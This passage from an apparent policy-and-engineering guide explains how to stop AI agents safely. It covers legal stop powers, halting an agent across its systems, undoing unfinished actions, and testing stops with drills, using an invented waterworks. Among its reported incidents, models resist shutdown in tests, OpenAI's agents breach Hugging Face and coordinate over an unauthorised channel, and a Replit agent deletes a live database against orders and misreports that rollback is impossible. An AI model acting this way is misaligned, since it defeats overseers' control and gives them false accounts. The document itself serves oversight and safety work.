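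The coding also contains errors. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed in about 80 per cent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. He then checked 24 incidents on which they had agreed, mostly harder cases, and changed the coding of 5. These changes show that two models can make the same mistake, but 5 in 24 is not an error rate for the whole study. The finding that institutions made most of the recorded stops is more reliable than the exact split between missing law and missing technology.

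### Who has the legal power now

Perez also examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI, and found a binding stop requirement in only seven. Three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The others mostly suspend a service or end a customer's right to use it. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. So many officials have this power that it is unclear who would use it.

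In the EU, public authorities can order an AI system off the market or out of service, but they may not operate the stop button that Article 14 of the AI Act requires. The duty to act during use falls on the deployer. Under Article 26(5), the deployer must monitor a high-risk system using the provider's instructions. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend its use and inform both the market surveillance authority and the provider or distributor. Lawmakers postponed these duties and the stop-button requirement along with other rules for high-risk systems.

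"Reason to consider" requires less than proof, so the waterworks need not find the cause first. But the duty depends on the deployer's judgement, and the deployer may know little about how the provider tested the agent. Perez recommends giving deployers access to the provider's testing records. A waterworks can ask for this access in its contract without waiting for the law to change. Article 26(5) also covers only the deployer's own use, so another town could keep running the same faulty agent.

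### American proposals

The United States has no federal law on who may stop a running AI system. The most detailed proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in January.

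The bill would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. It would not cover a waterworks, but it might cover the company behind the agent's model. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that developers would have to keep the ability to restrict access, reduce computing power, disable individual abilities or shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these steps after a "covered incident", for example if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, or if its unintended conduct killed at least 10 people. A company that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day.

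The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents prompted the bill, but the bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill covers only incidents that occur outside structured testing and involve a system offered to third parties. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models, but would let the companies decide whether to use it. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent on 16 September 2026 and that Senator Rand Paul objected. A single objection defeats such a request, but the Senate can still take up the bill. Another House bill, the Frontier Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict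 a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut down the training, the model and every derivative under their control. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. A narrower Californian proposal, the PAUSE Act, would have required a companion chatbot to stop replying if a user showed credible signs of crisis twice within 72 hours. The chatbot could have resumed only after a human moderator had reviewed the case. Perez records that the proposal did not become law. The state's existing law on frontier models, S.B. 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents but gives nobody the power to interrupt a model.

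### Should governments be able to order a shutdown?

Supporters point out, as Lieu does in Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), that AI companies have no legal obligation to keep a way to shut down their own systems. A company also has a financial interest in deciding that its product is safe enough to keep running. The Fable 5 episode showed that a government without a dedicated power to stop a system may use one designed for something else. In that case it used export controls, which gave Anthropic's customers no assurance about when the service would return or what would have to change first.

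The most practical objection is that stopping a model could also stop the services that depend on it. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The revenue and computing thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt most such software, but it would still fail if its underlying model were shut down. The bill calls for proportionate orders, so a company might disable one ability before shutting down a whole model. Officials could also require developers to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. A developer's backup would not help if the order covered it too, so a hospital or waterworks would still need its own fallback.

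Abuse is harder to rule out. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, says in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch' Act Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that the power is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways". The undisclosed grounds for the June directive give that worry some support. Under the bill, a company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, receive a decision within five days and then go to a federal appeals court, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for resuming service. Perez would require emergency orders to state their reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and set conditions for resuming service. With those additions, a statutory power looks better than leaving governments to improvise.

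A shutdown mechanism also gives attackers a new target. Someone who forged an order or broke into a developer's shutdown controls might disable thousands of services at once. Under the bill, the company would carry out each order and the government would have no direct access to its servers, so there would be no central switch to seize. The developers' own controls would still be attractive targets and would need at least the protection described above for the waterworks' remote stop.

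Thierer also doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and fears that companies would do only the legal minimum. He has a point about speed, because the government has to know whom to order, and Hugging Face stopped its intruders before it knew whose agents they were. That delay is a good reason not to rely on government orders alone, but a weak reason to deny the government the power to act when a known system keeps causing harm.

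### One page for the waterworks

The works puts its allocation of authority on one page and displays it beside every emergency button. The arrangements are invented.

| Who | May stop without asking anyone | Proof required | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on site, including contractors and visitors | The whole agent, with the emergency button | None | They tell the operator what they saw |
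| Operator on shift | The whole agent or any one function; the outlet | None for the emergency button; a badge for the other controls | The operator calls the duty manager |
| Independent instrument | The agent's control of the pump; the outlet, if the water is still over the limit after the switch | A direct connection that the agent cannot reach | The head of water quality answers for the limits |
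| Customer service staff | The agent's messages | A staff login that the agent cannot use | The duty manager decides whether to send a correction |
| Buyer | The agent's chemical orders | A personal login to the ordering system | The buyer checks for orders already placed |
| Duty manager, on site or at home | The whole agent or any one function | A signed command | The manager phones the operator |
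| Company that supplies the agent | The agent, if the company finds a fault in it; never the conventional controller or the staff's warning channel | A signed command | The company phones the operator at once |
| Public authority | Nothing directly; it gives a lawful order to the works | The operator calls back on a number already on file | The operator carries out the order and records its legal basis |

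Four rules go underneath the table:

- Nobody may cancel another person's stop while the danger is unresolved, whatever their rank.
- Permission to stop does not include permission to restart.
- Every named role has a deputy who is reachable at any hour.
- If a caller claiming to be from an authority reports a danger, the operator may stop the agent immediately and check the caller's identity afterwards, but checks it before closing the outlet on the caller's word alone.

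## Stopping an agent and dealing with its unfinished actions

When someone presses the emergency button at the waterworks, the conventional controller takes over the pump and the agent can no longer place orders or send messages. But an order may already be on its way to the supplier, and half of a batch of texts may have reached people's phones. The waterworks needs a safe abort, which means ending an operation partway without leaving behind anything that causes further harm. It has to halt the agent everywhere it can act, then deal with each action the agent left unfinished.

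The law gives little guidance on how to do this. Perez found that none of the seven instruments with binding stop requirements fully explains how to coordinate a stop or what to preserve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) offered more practical advice on 20 August 2026 in *Managing the cyber risk of agentic AI*. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

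Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. Ending the AI process may not be enough. The NCSC also recommends controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

### Seven places to halt an agent

An agent is spread over several systems. The model, which often runs on another company's servers, selects each action, and a separate program carries it out, for example by placing an order. That program uses passwords, a network connection, queues of waiting jobs and accounts with other companies, and it may start more agents to share the work.

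| Place | What stops | What may continue | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The agent gets no new decisions | Steps the program already holds; a switch to another model | The company that runs the model; the deployer controls its own connection |
| Program that runs the steps | No new step starts | Requests already sent; an automatic restart | The deployer, or the supplier if it hosts the program |
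| Credentials, such as passwords and digital keys | New logins | Sessions that are already open | The deployer and the companies that issued them |
| Network access | Traffic through the blocked connection | Work on the same machine; agents running elsewhere | The deployer's network staff or its cloud provider |
| Queued jobs | Jobs still waiting | Jobs that another system has already accepted | Whoever runs each queue |
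| Other agents it has started | The agents that staff know about | Any that are missing from the list | Whoever runs the machines they are on |
| Accounts held elsewhere | New actions through that account | Standing orders and scheduled jobs | The company that holds the account |

Cutting the connection to the model prevents new decisions, but a program that already holds a list of ten steps may carry out all ten. A network block doesn't always cut that connection. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network access: unrestricted internet, an approved list of destinations, the model service alone, and no outside access. At the most restricted level, the model runs inside the agent's own isolated environment, so the program can still reach it after staff unplug the network.

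Credentials can be slow to withdraw. If an outside service checks a digital key only once an hour, the agent could keep using it for up to an hour after the works cancels it. The NCSC recommends credentials with the shortest practical lifetime. It also suggests using a proxy, a program that adds the credential to each request so that the agent never holds it. The proxy is mainly meant to limit what a faulty or hijacked agent can reach, but it also lets staff stop the agent faster, because they can close the proxy without waiting for every outside service to react. Each agent should also have its own identity, because cancelling a shared login could lock out the employees who use it.

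When people stop an agent, they can easily miss other agents it has started. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) offers one remedy in its design for controlling agents while they work: an agent has only those permissions that every person and agent above it in the chain also has. Suppose the works lets its agent order chemicals and send messages, and the agent starts a helper that may only send messages. If the works withdraws the first agent's permission to send messages, the helper has no permissions left, even if it runs on a server nobody has found. For this to work, the system must check the whole chain before every action, not just when the helper starts.

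Sometimes the people under threat control none of the agent's systems. In the July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face's security team and its defensive agents could act only from Hugging Face's side, and OpenAI took four days to trace the activity to itself. To make tracing easier, the NCSC encourages organisations to put identifying information in their agents' outgoing communications. A supplier that received a strange order from the waterworks agent would then know which organisation to contact.

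In tests, some AI models have acted against attempts to shut them down, so the stop must not depend on the model's cooperation. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines its principle of interruptibility as people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions safely at any point, using controls that the agent cannot tamper with. It places these controls outside the agent's reasoning, as privileges of the surrounding system. The report has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and collects recommendations and developers' accounts of their own practice, so it shows wide agreement on the principle but doesn't measure how well the controls work.

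At the works, the outside control is a gateway, a separate program through which every request from the agent must pass.

### What to halt first

The fastest and broadest measures should come first. A defensible order is:

1. Put any equipment that the agent controls into its safe state.
2. Close the gateway to new requests, but keep recording the replies to old ones.
3. Hold every queue, including those at other companies that accept a hold command.
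4. Cancel the agent's credentials and end its open sessions, starting with those that could do most harm.
5. Stop the other agents it has started, and cut the connection to the model.
6. Turn off automatic restarts, pause the program, copy its memory, and only then shut it down.
7. Ask outside companies to block any remaining accounts and to keep their logs.

The emergency button should carry out the first three steps by itself, because an operator can't work through a list in a few seconds.

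Incoming replies should still be recorded after the stop because they show which actions went through. If the supplier's confirmation arrives just after the stop and nothing records it, staff won't know whether the works has bought a tanker of disinfectant. But if the agent is leaking private data or an attacker controls it, staff should cut traffic in both directions and check the orders by phone.

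Stopping an agent quickly can destroy evidence, mostly in the program's working memory. Cutting the power erases the agent's current instructions, its plan and any half-written request, which investigators may need to work out what went wrong. Copying the memory first preserves all of this but leaves the agent running. In a made-up example, an agent sends 200 messages a minute and the copy takes three minutes, so another 600 people could get a false message before it finishes. Closing the gateway first might take five seconds, in which the agent would send about 17 messages, and staff could then copy the memory without rushing. Stopping the agent's outside actions usually destroys little evidence and should almost always come first.

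If staff have no quick way to isolate the agent, they should cut the power and accept the loss of evidence. Investigators can often reconstruct part of what happened from the records of companies that received the agent's requests, but further harm may be permanent.

Preparation makes the choice easier. According to Turner, the NCSC wants organisations to have the agent's transcripts and traces, access logs, and records of proxy activity and network traffic, all protected and, if possible, unalterable. If the works continuously copies these records to a store that the agent can't reach, a power cut loses only the last few seconds of them. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the NCSC also advises running the agent, its supporting systems and the model service separately where possible. Staff can then switch off the agent without switching off the equipment that records it.

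### Sorting what the agent had begun

Tallam identifies seven points at which an outside control can step in: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, chooses a tool, fills in the details of the request, sends the request, receives the result, and completes the record. Sending the request, which Tallam calls "action commit", is the important boundary for an abort. Blocking the request before then has no effect on the outside world, but once it is sent, someone has to cancel or undo whatever it caused.

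At the moment of the stop, each action belongs in one of four groups:

| State | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | The request has not left the gateway | Delete it |
| In flight | The request has left, but nobody knows the result | Find out, then cancel or finish it |
| Completed but reversible | It took effect, and someone can undo it | Undo it if it was wrong |
| Irreversible | It took effect, and nobody can undo it | Limit the harm and tell the people affected |

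In-flight actions are the hardest to deal with because a missing reply could mean that the request never arrived, that it arrived and failed, or that it succeeded but the reply was lost. Until staff know which happened, they should plan for the worst, which usually means assuming that a harmful action succeeded and a helpful one didn't.

Whether an action is reversible often depends on who tries to reverse it. ASD (2026), the Australian government's cyber security agency, describes an AI assistant that was booking gym classes for its user. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not put that customer back. The gym's staff might have been able to, at least until the class took place. An action therefore belongs in the irreversible group only when nobody, including the company it affected, can undo it in time.

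Staff also should not rely on the agent to tell them what they can recover. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then told him that a rollback would not work. Lemkin tried one anyway and recovered the data.

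A stop button would probably not have helped Lemkin, because the deletion was over before he could react. His instruction to change nothing didn't protect the database either, because the agent still had permission to delete it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, which removes the agent's access to the live data.

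### Checkpoints and request numbers

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the agent's state at a known moment, such as just before it sends an order. The copy shows what the agent had done and was about to do. Tallam's design saves a checkpoint before the agent sends each request, so that the system can roll back to it later. Checkpoints use storage, so a small organisation might reasonably save them only before actions that are hard to undo.

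Restoring a checkpoint changes the agent but not the outside world. If staff return the agent to the moment before it ordered chemicals, the supplier still has the order. The restored agent has no record of it, so it will probably order again.

Unique request numbers prevent the second delivery:

1. Before the order leaves, the gateway gives it a number, such as 7315, and saves the number.
2. The gateway sends the order and the number together.
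3. The supplier processes the order and stores the number with the result.
4. If no reply comes, the gateway sends the same order again with the same number.
5. The supplier finds 7315 in its records and returns the earlier result instead of sending another tanker.

Engineers call such a number an idempotency token. The token only works if the repeated order carries the original number, so the gateway should assign it and match it to the task. A model that generates its own numbers could easily use a new one on the second attempt. The supplier also has to keep the numbers long enough. If it deletes them after 24 hours, an order that the works repeats after a weekend will count as new.

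### Undoing a chain of actions

Databases handle unfinished work by grouping changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all, so a failure halfway through leaves none of the changes in place. To do this, a database often locks the records involved until the transaction ends. Locking is impractical when a task takes hours, and impossible when some of the records belong to another company.

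In *Sagas* (1987), the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long task into short transactions, and pairing each one with a compensating action. A compensating action is a new action that undoes or offsets one already completed. Suppose a task has four steps, T1 to T4, and the compensating actions for the first three are C1 to C3. If T4 fails before it has any effect, the system runs:

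T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

The compensating actions run in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, an agent might prepare a water tank for cleaning by opening a bypass pipe and then closing the tank's outlet. Undoing these steps in their original order would close the bypass while the outlet was still shut, which would cut off the town's water. Undoing them in reverse opens the outlet before closing the bypass, so the water keeps flowing.

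Tallam applies the saga pattern to AI agents by requiring a compensating instruction for each permitted action that has outside effects. Permission to place an order, for example, would include permission to cancel it if the reason for allowing it no longer held. Bengio and colleagues report a similar idea from Google Cloud, an "undo stack" that groups an agent's actions so that staff can reverse the whole group at once.

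These designs are sound, but there is little evidence that they work for agents. Tallam tested only the core software that makes and records decisions, not a whole system with a live agent, and acknowledges that current software falls furthest short of the design on rollback. A works shouldn't assume that a product with an "undo" button can undo anything outside that product.

A saga also lacks some of a transaction's protection, because other people can see the half-finished state and act on it before the compensation runs. The compensating action can fail too, so it should have its own request number to make retrying it safe. Designers can avoid some of these problems by putting the irreversible step last. For example, a benefits program that checks the claim, reserves the money and then pays can stop at any point before the payment and still undo what it has done.

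### The abort, step by step

Once the pump and any other equipment are in a safe state, the works can follow the same six steps whatever the agent was doing.

1. Block new actions. Close the gateway, then halt the agent in the other places in the order given above.
2. List every open action, and sort the list into the four groups. Use the records of the gateway, the queues and the companies that receive the agent's requests. The agent's own account may add an action to the list but should never remove one.
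3. Cancel or finish each in-flight action. Ask the receiving company what happened, quoting the request number. Cancel if that leaves nothing half done. Finish if the halfway state is worse than either end, as when money has left one account and not reached the other.
4. Run the compensating actions, starting with the latest. Check that each has worked before starting the next, and give any that fails to a named person.
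5. Confirm from outside the agent that activity has ended. Check the pump, the supplier's order list and the phone company's log.
6. Save the records, including every decision that staff made during the abort.

A person or a simple, fixed program should finish the work in step 3, because letting the agent do it would return control to the system that staff have just stopped.

Step 4 applies only to actions that were wrong or that make no sense on their own. If the agent had correctly sent 150 water bills before the stop, recalling them would confuse customers for no benefit. Someone who knows the work has to decide which actions Step 4 applies to, and may need an hour. There is usually time for this, because by then the agent can do nothing new.

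The person who stops an agent may be unable to undo its effects. Bengio and colleagues assign the task of undoing them to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs, which may be the deployer, the platform provider, or both. The contract that specifies who will stop an agent should therefore also specify who will cancel its unfinished actions.

Step 5 takes longer than people expect. If an agent has a job that runs every night, ten quiet minutes are little evidence that it has stopped, so staff should check the schedules and keep watching until the longest interval between jobs has passed. A blocked request after the stop shows that the gateway is working, but also that something is still trying to act.

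Although saving the records comes last, staff should copy anything they will change during the abort before changing it. If they delete a batch of wrong messages before copying the list of recipients, they may not be able to tell whom the agent misled.

### Where compensation fails

Correcting a false message doesn't make people forget it. Some will never read the correction, and others will already have acted on the false message. If a family drank contaminated water because they read in a text that it was safe, they need medical help more than a correction.

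A bank may be able to stop a transfer that is still in progress, but once the money arrives, getting it back usually depends on the recipient. If the recipient has spent it, the payer may have a legal claim but no money. Completed trades are also hard to reverse, and nobody could simply cancel Knight Capital's. Leaked personal data is even harder to contain, because deleting one copy doesn't reveal how many others exist.

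Compensation can also cause harm. An agency that automatically reclaims mistaken benefit payments could leave families unable to pay rent, even though the mistake was not theirs. The agency should let a caseworker agree to slower repayment or write off the money.

Tallam deals with irreversible actions before they happen. The organisation classifies each kind of action as fully, partly or not compensable, and the agent needs explicit authorisation for those that are not compensable. This is sensible if the classification reflects what happens to people and not just what the software can do. For example, a messaging program may well have a "recall" function that removes a text from the sender's records after the recipient has read it.

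A delay can make some of these actions reversible for a while. If routine texts wait in the gateway for ten minutes, stopping the agent within that time leaves nothing to correct. Emergency warnings can't wait that long, but the works' staff send those through a separate account.

The surest protection is to limit the agent's access from the start. ASD's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with the NCSC and other national agencies, advises organisations never to grant an agent broad or unrestricted access. If an agent has access to two accounts rather than forty, the organisation has far fewer places to search after stopping it.

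### One order and 400 messages

This example is invented. At 14:00 on a Monday, the waterworks agent starts texting 400 households that their water will be off the next morning, but the repair is on Wednesday. The gateway sends 200 texts a minute. The agent has also just ordered a full tanker of disinfectant. An engineer who lives on one of the affected streets gets the text, sees the mistake and presses the emergency button at 14:01.

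The conventional controller takes over the pump, and the gateway closes with half the texts still inside it. If the agent had handed all 400 to the phone company as a single batch, the rest would have gone out even with the agent switched off. The duty manager and the buyer list the open actions:

| Action | State at 14:01 | What the works does |
|---|---|---|
| 200 texts in the gateway | Not started | Deletes them after copying the list |
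| 12 texts with no delivery receipt | In flight | Assumes that they arrived |
| 188 delivered texts | Irreversible | Sends a correction |
| Chemical order 7315 | In flight | Asks the supplier, then cancels |
| A booking of the unloading bay for the tanker | Completed but reversible | Releases the bay |
| Cancellation of a tank inspection that needed the same bay | Completed but reversible | Books the inspection again |

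The buyer measures the tank by hand and finds nine days' stock and no room for a full load. The supplier confirms that it has order 7315 and that the tanker hasn't left, so the buyer cancels the order and the works pays a $150 fee. If the supplier had found no trace of the order, the buyer would have asked it to refuse order 7315 if it arrived late. If the tanker had already left, gate staff would have had to turn it away before it unloaded.

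The agent cancelled the inspection, then booked the bay and placed the order. The buyer undoes these in reverse order, because the inspector can't use the bay while it is reserved for a tanker. The inspector has meanwhile accepted another job and can come only on Friday, so the compensation is incomplete and the inspection will be three days late.

To correct the texts, the duty manager uses the staff account to message all 400 households, giving the right day and telling them to ignore any earlier text that said Tuesday. Writing only to the 188 confirmed recipients would have left up to 12 households misled, and the other 200 needed notice of the repair anyway. A correction may not help someone who has already moved a home dialysis session, which needs running water, from Tuesday to Wednesday, so the manager also phones the households on those streets that have told the works about a medical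 need for water.

By 15:00 the phone company's log shows no activity from the agent since 14:01, and the supplier has no new orders. The operator keeps watching overnight because some of the agent's jobs run only once a day. At 02:00 the gateway blocks a request to buy disinfectant. The request came from a second agent, which the first had started months earlier to track chemical prices. Nobody had put this second agent on the list. The operator shuts it down and starts watching for another full day.

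## Testing the stop and restarting afterwards

A realistic test of the emergency stop would probably have exposed the second agent that appeared at 02:00, which had been running for months. Staff notice within hours when a pump they depend on all day breaks, but a broken stop can go unnoticed for years because nobody needs it until there is an emergency.

On 22 February 1983, an automatic safety system signalled a reactor at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey to shut down. Either of two circuit breakers could have shut it down by cutting the power that held up the control rods, but neither opened. An operator shut the reactor down manually about three seconds later. According to *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, investigators concentrated on the manual shutdown and missed the failed breakers. The plant restarted, and on 25 February both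 breakers failed again. This time 25 seconds passed before operators intervened, and reviewers discovered the first failure only afterwards.

*Fission Stories #106*, by the Union of Concerned Scientists, reports that control-room and computer data had shown the failure on 22 February, but staff did not recognise it. The regulator fined the owner $850,000, its largest fine until then. A latch had jammed in both breakers, and the manual shutdown worked because it also operated a second release mechanism. Because the manual shutdown's success had hidden the other stop's failure, a test should record which mechanism caused the stop.

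### The probability that a stop will fail

Suppose a stop develops λ faults a year that would prevent it from working and that nobody would notice without a test. Staff test it every T years, find any such fault and repair it quickly. The stop works just after a test, and the probability that it has failed t years later is about λ × t, as long as that number is small. The probability therefore rises steadily from 0 to λ × T just before the next test, and its average is half of the final value:

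average probability of failure on demand ≈ λ × T / 2

"On demand" means when the stop is needed. If the waterworks' stop develops 0.1 such faults a year, which is one every ten years, then with yearly tests its chance of failing on demand is 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05, or one emergency in 20. With monthly tests, the chance is 0.1 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.004, which is one emergency in 240.

IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, divides these probabilities into safety integrity levels:

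| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | The waterworks' stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to under 0.1 | 0.05, with yearly tests |
| 2 | 0.001 to under 0.01 | 0.004, with monthly tests |
| 3 | 0.0001 to under 0.001 | |
| 4 | 0.00001 to under 0.0001 | |

Testing the stop more often moves it from the first range to the second without any new equipment. The number alone doesn't qualify the stop for the level, because the standard also has requirements for how engineers design and build the system.

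The formula suits only stops that people rarely need. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits it to stops with at most one demand a year, and advises that demands per year multiplied by T should be much less than 1. If the works had one emergency and one test a year, the emergency could easily reveal the fault before the test did.

A test that checks only part of the stop can leave failures in the rest hidden. HSE gives the example of a valve that has 0.016 dangerous failures a year and a full test every four years, so its average probability of failure is 0.032. Adding a partial test every three months, which can detect 0.009 of those failures, reduces the average to 0.015. Even hourly partial tests would reduce it only to 0.014, because the other 0.007 failures a year can still stay hidden for up to four years. A waterworks that presses its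 button every month but never lets the conventional controller dose real water has the same problem. Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, write that assuming tests find every hidden failure is overly optimistic in many applications, because deliberately upsetting a real process is often impractical or dangerous.

Testing too often can also make a shutdown system less reliable. After the Salem failures, the owner proposed testing the breakers' second release mechanism every seven days. Houston, a manager at the regulator, argued in the memo *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1* (1983) that every 30 days was enough. Staff might not restore the system properly after a test, and during a test a single fault elsewhere could prevent an automatic shutdown.

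### Why software is different

The formula assumes that a part breaks at some moment and stays broken until a test finds it. Because software doesn't wear out, *Qualitative Considerations on PFDavg and Bernoulli-pfd* treats it as having a constant probability of failing each time it is needed. Repeating the same test every month does not lower that probability, although it catches a program that has frozen and needs restarting. An update can change the probability suddenly. For software, IEC 61508 relies mainly on methods of development and checking, which become stricter at higher levels.

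### What successful drills prove

Suppose the stop fails in a proportion p of drills. The probability that n drills in a row succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a perfect record, set this probability to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). After 30 drills without a failure, the works can be 95 per cent confident only that its stop fails less than about 10 per cent of the time. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take 300 drills without a failure, or 25 years of monthly testing. Confirming the figure of 0.004 would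 take 750 drills and more than 60 years.

The works therefore can't get λ from its own drills and needs failure records from many similar devices. The rule also assumes that the drills resemble real emergencies and that the stop doesn't change, so the count restarts after a significant software update.

According to papers filed with Houston's memo, the maker of Salem's breakers would test each replacement release mechanism 25 times, and staff would then test each breaker at least ten times. Thirty-five straight successes would show a failure rate below about 9 per cent. That was a sensible check on a repair, but it could not show that the whole shutdown system met the regulator's goal of 3 failures in 100,000 demands.

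### Running a drill

A drill should test the whole response:

1. Choose the conditions. The agent should be busy, with jobs waiting and its helper agents running. Some drills should take place at night or at high flow, without warning the shift.
2. Inject a harmless fault. The works can feed its independent instrument a bottled sample containing too much disinfectant, so that nobody has to overdose the town's water.
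3. Time detection, decision, action and settling separately, and compare each with the time budget.
4. Confirm from records outside the agent that all its activity has ended.
5. Leave the fallback in charge under real load, including the morning peak and the low flow at night.
6. Restore the system, and have a second person check that the stop is ready for use again.

In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests a similar drill for agents on broadband networks. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a notice to a supplier and a queued account update, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone independently checks the queue, the credentials, the delegated tasks and the logs. Tsipursky rightly does not accept a green light on a dashboard as proof that the agent has stopped. In a hypothetical case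 from Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an operator sees confirmation that a military logistics system has stopped, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments.

A shutdown drill needs to stop all the agents that work together, not just one of them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* cites the intrusion at Hugging Face. Investigators at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately had communicated through an unauthorised message board. Stopping one of them would have shown little about whether the rest would stop.

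Real incidents help show whether the times are short enough. Eurasia Review reports that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test and, within an hour, ended the runs and isolated the machines. An hour was fast enough in that case but would be too slow for the waterworks.

A drill fails if any step takes too long, any action gets out of the system after the stop, the fallback leaves its safe range, or a person has to intervene in an automatic step. Staff must record every failure. If they repeat a drill until it passes and count only the last attempt, the 3 / n bound on the failure rate is invalid.

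### When one cause disables everything

A second stop helps much less if the same event can disable both. Houston calculated how often Salem would have to test its breakers to reach the regulator's goal. Testing every 35 days would be enough if the two breakers failed independently, but they would need testing about every six days if they behaved as a single system. He warned that both calculations might be grossly oversimplified.

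The probability that two independent stops have both failed is (λ × t)², which averages λ² × T² / 3 between tests. For two waterworks stops that each have 0.1 faults a year and are tested monthly, the average is about 0.00002. If one fault in ten has a cause that disables both stops, those shared faults add 0.01 × (1/12) / 2, or about 0.0004, which is 18 times as much. The waterworks would gain more by removing shared causes than by buying a third stop of the same kind.

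*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that layered protections for networks of AI agents are robust if the layers' failures are largely uncorrelated. At a works, the most likely causes of several layers failing together are fairly ordinary.

| Shared cause | How it defeats the stop | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Login service | Staff can't log in to stop a faulty agent | A button that needs no login |
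| Network | The stop command never reaches the agent | A direct cable, and a fallback that takes over when instructions cease |
| Cloud supplier | The agent, its monitor and its fallback fail together | A conventional controller on site |
| Sensor | The agent and the trip believe the same wrong reading | A separate instrument of a different type |
| Software update | The same mistake reaches the agent and the gateway | Updates on different days, with a drill between them |
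| Maintenance | One technician makes the same mistake on both stops | Different technicians, or a second person who checks the work |

A diagram of these connections is useful, but people forget to include some of them. A drill in which staff disconnect the login service before pressing the stop button is better evidence that the button works without it.

### Who should check the result

Salem's staff had the evidence of the first failure and overlooked it, so the team that runs a stop should not be the only one to read the results. At the waterworks, someone from another department should examine the raw records of every drill. For functions graded Catastrophic, an outside engineer should also run a drill each year and choose when it takes place and which fault it tests.

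Tsipursky argues that an outside evaluator can confirm that an agent's access really ends, even when the supplier reports no problems. There is little evidence yet on how much outside evaluation improves AI stops. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) still lists how to evaluate and verify a shutdown among the questions that officials may need to answer. California has asked experts for recommendations on independent checks, but an opinion piece in Gulf News points out that this doesn't show that a reliable shutdown mechanism exists. METR's investigation showed that outsiders can reconstruct what agents did, but it did not test a stop.

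Nuclear power has a firmer precedent. In *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked reactor operators across the country to report under oath within 120 days on their reviews, maintenance and testing. Outside checks also have limits, because an outside engineer sees the system for only a few days and may depend on the client for payment and access. Engineers are harder to mislead if they have the raw logs rather than a summary.

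### Conditions for restarting

Resetting an emergency stop only makes a restart possible. The works should restart the agent only when it can meet all of these conditions:

- Staff know the cause and have fixed it, or have contained it so that it can't do the same harm again.
- The people affected are protected. Bad water is no longer reaching taps, and anyone who needs a warning or medical help has had it.
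- The stop worked as designed, or staff have repaired it and it has passed a drill.
- Someone other than the person who pressed the button approves the restart.
- The agent returns in stages, with tighter trips than usual.

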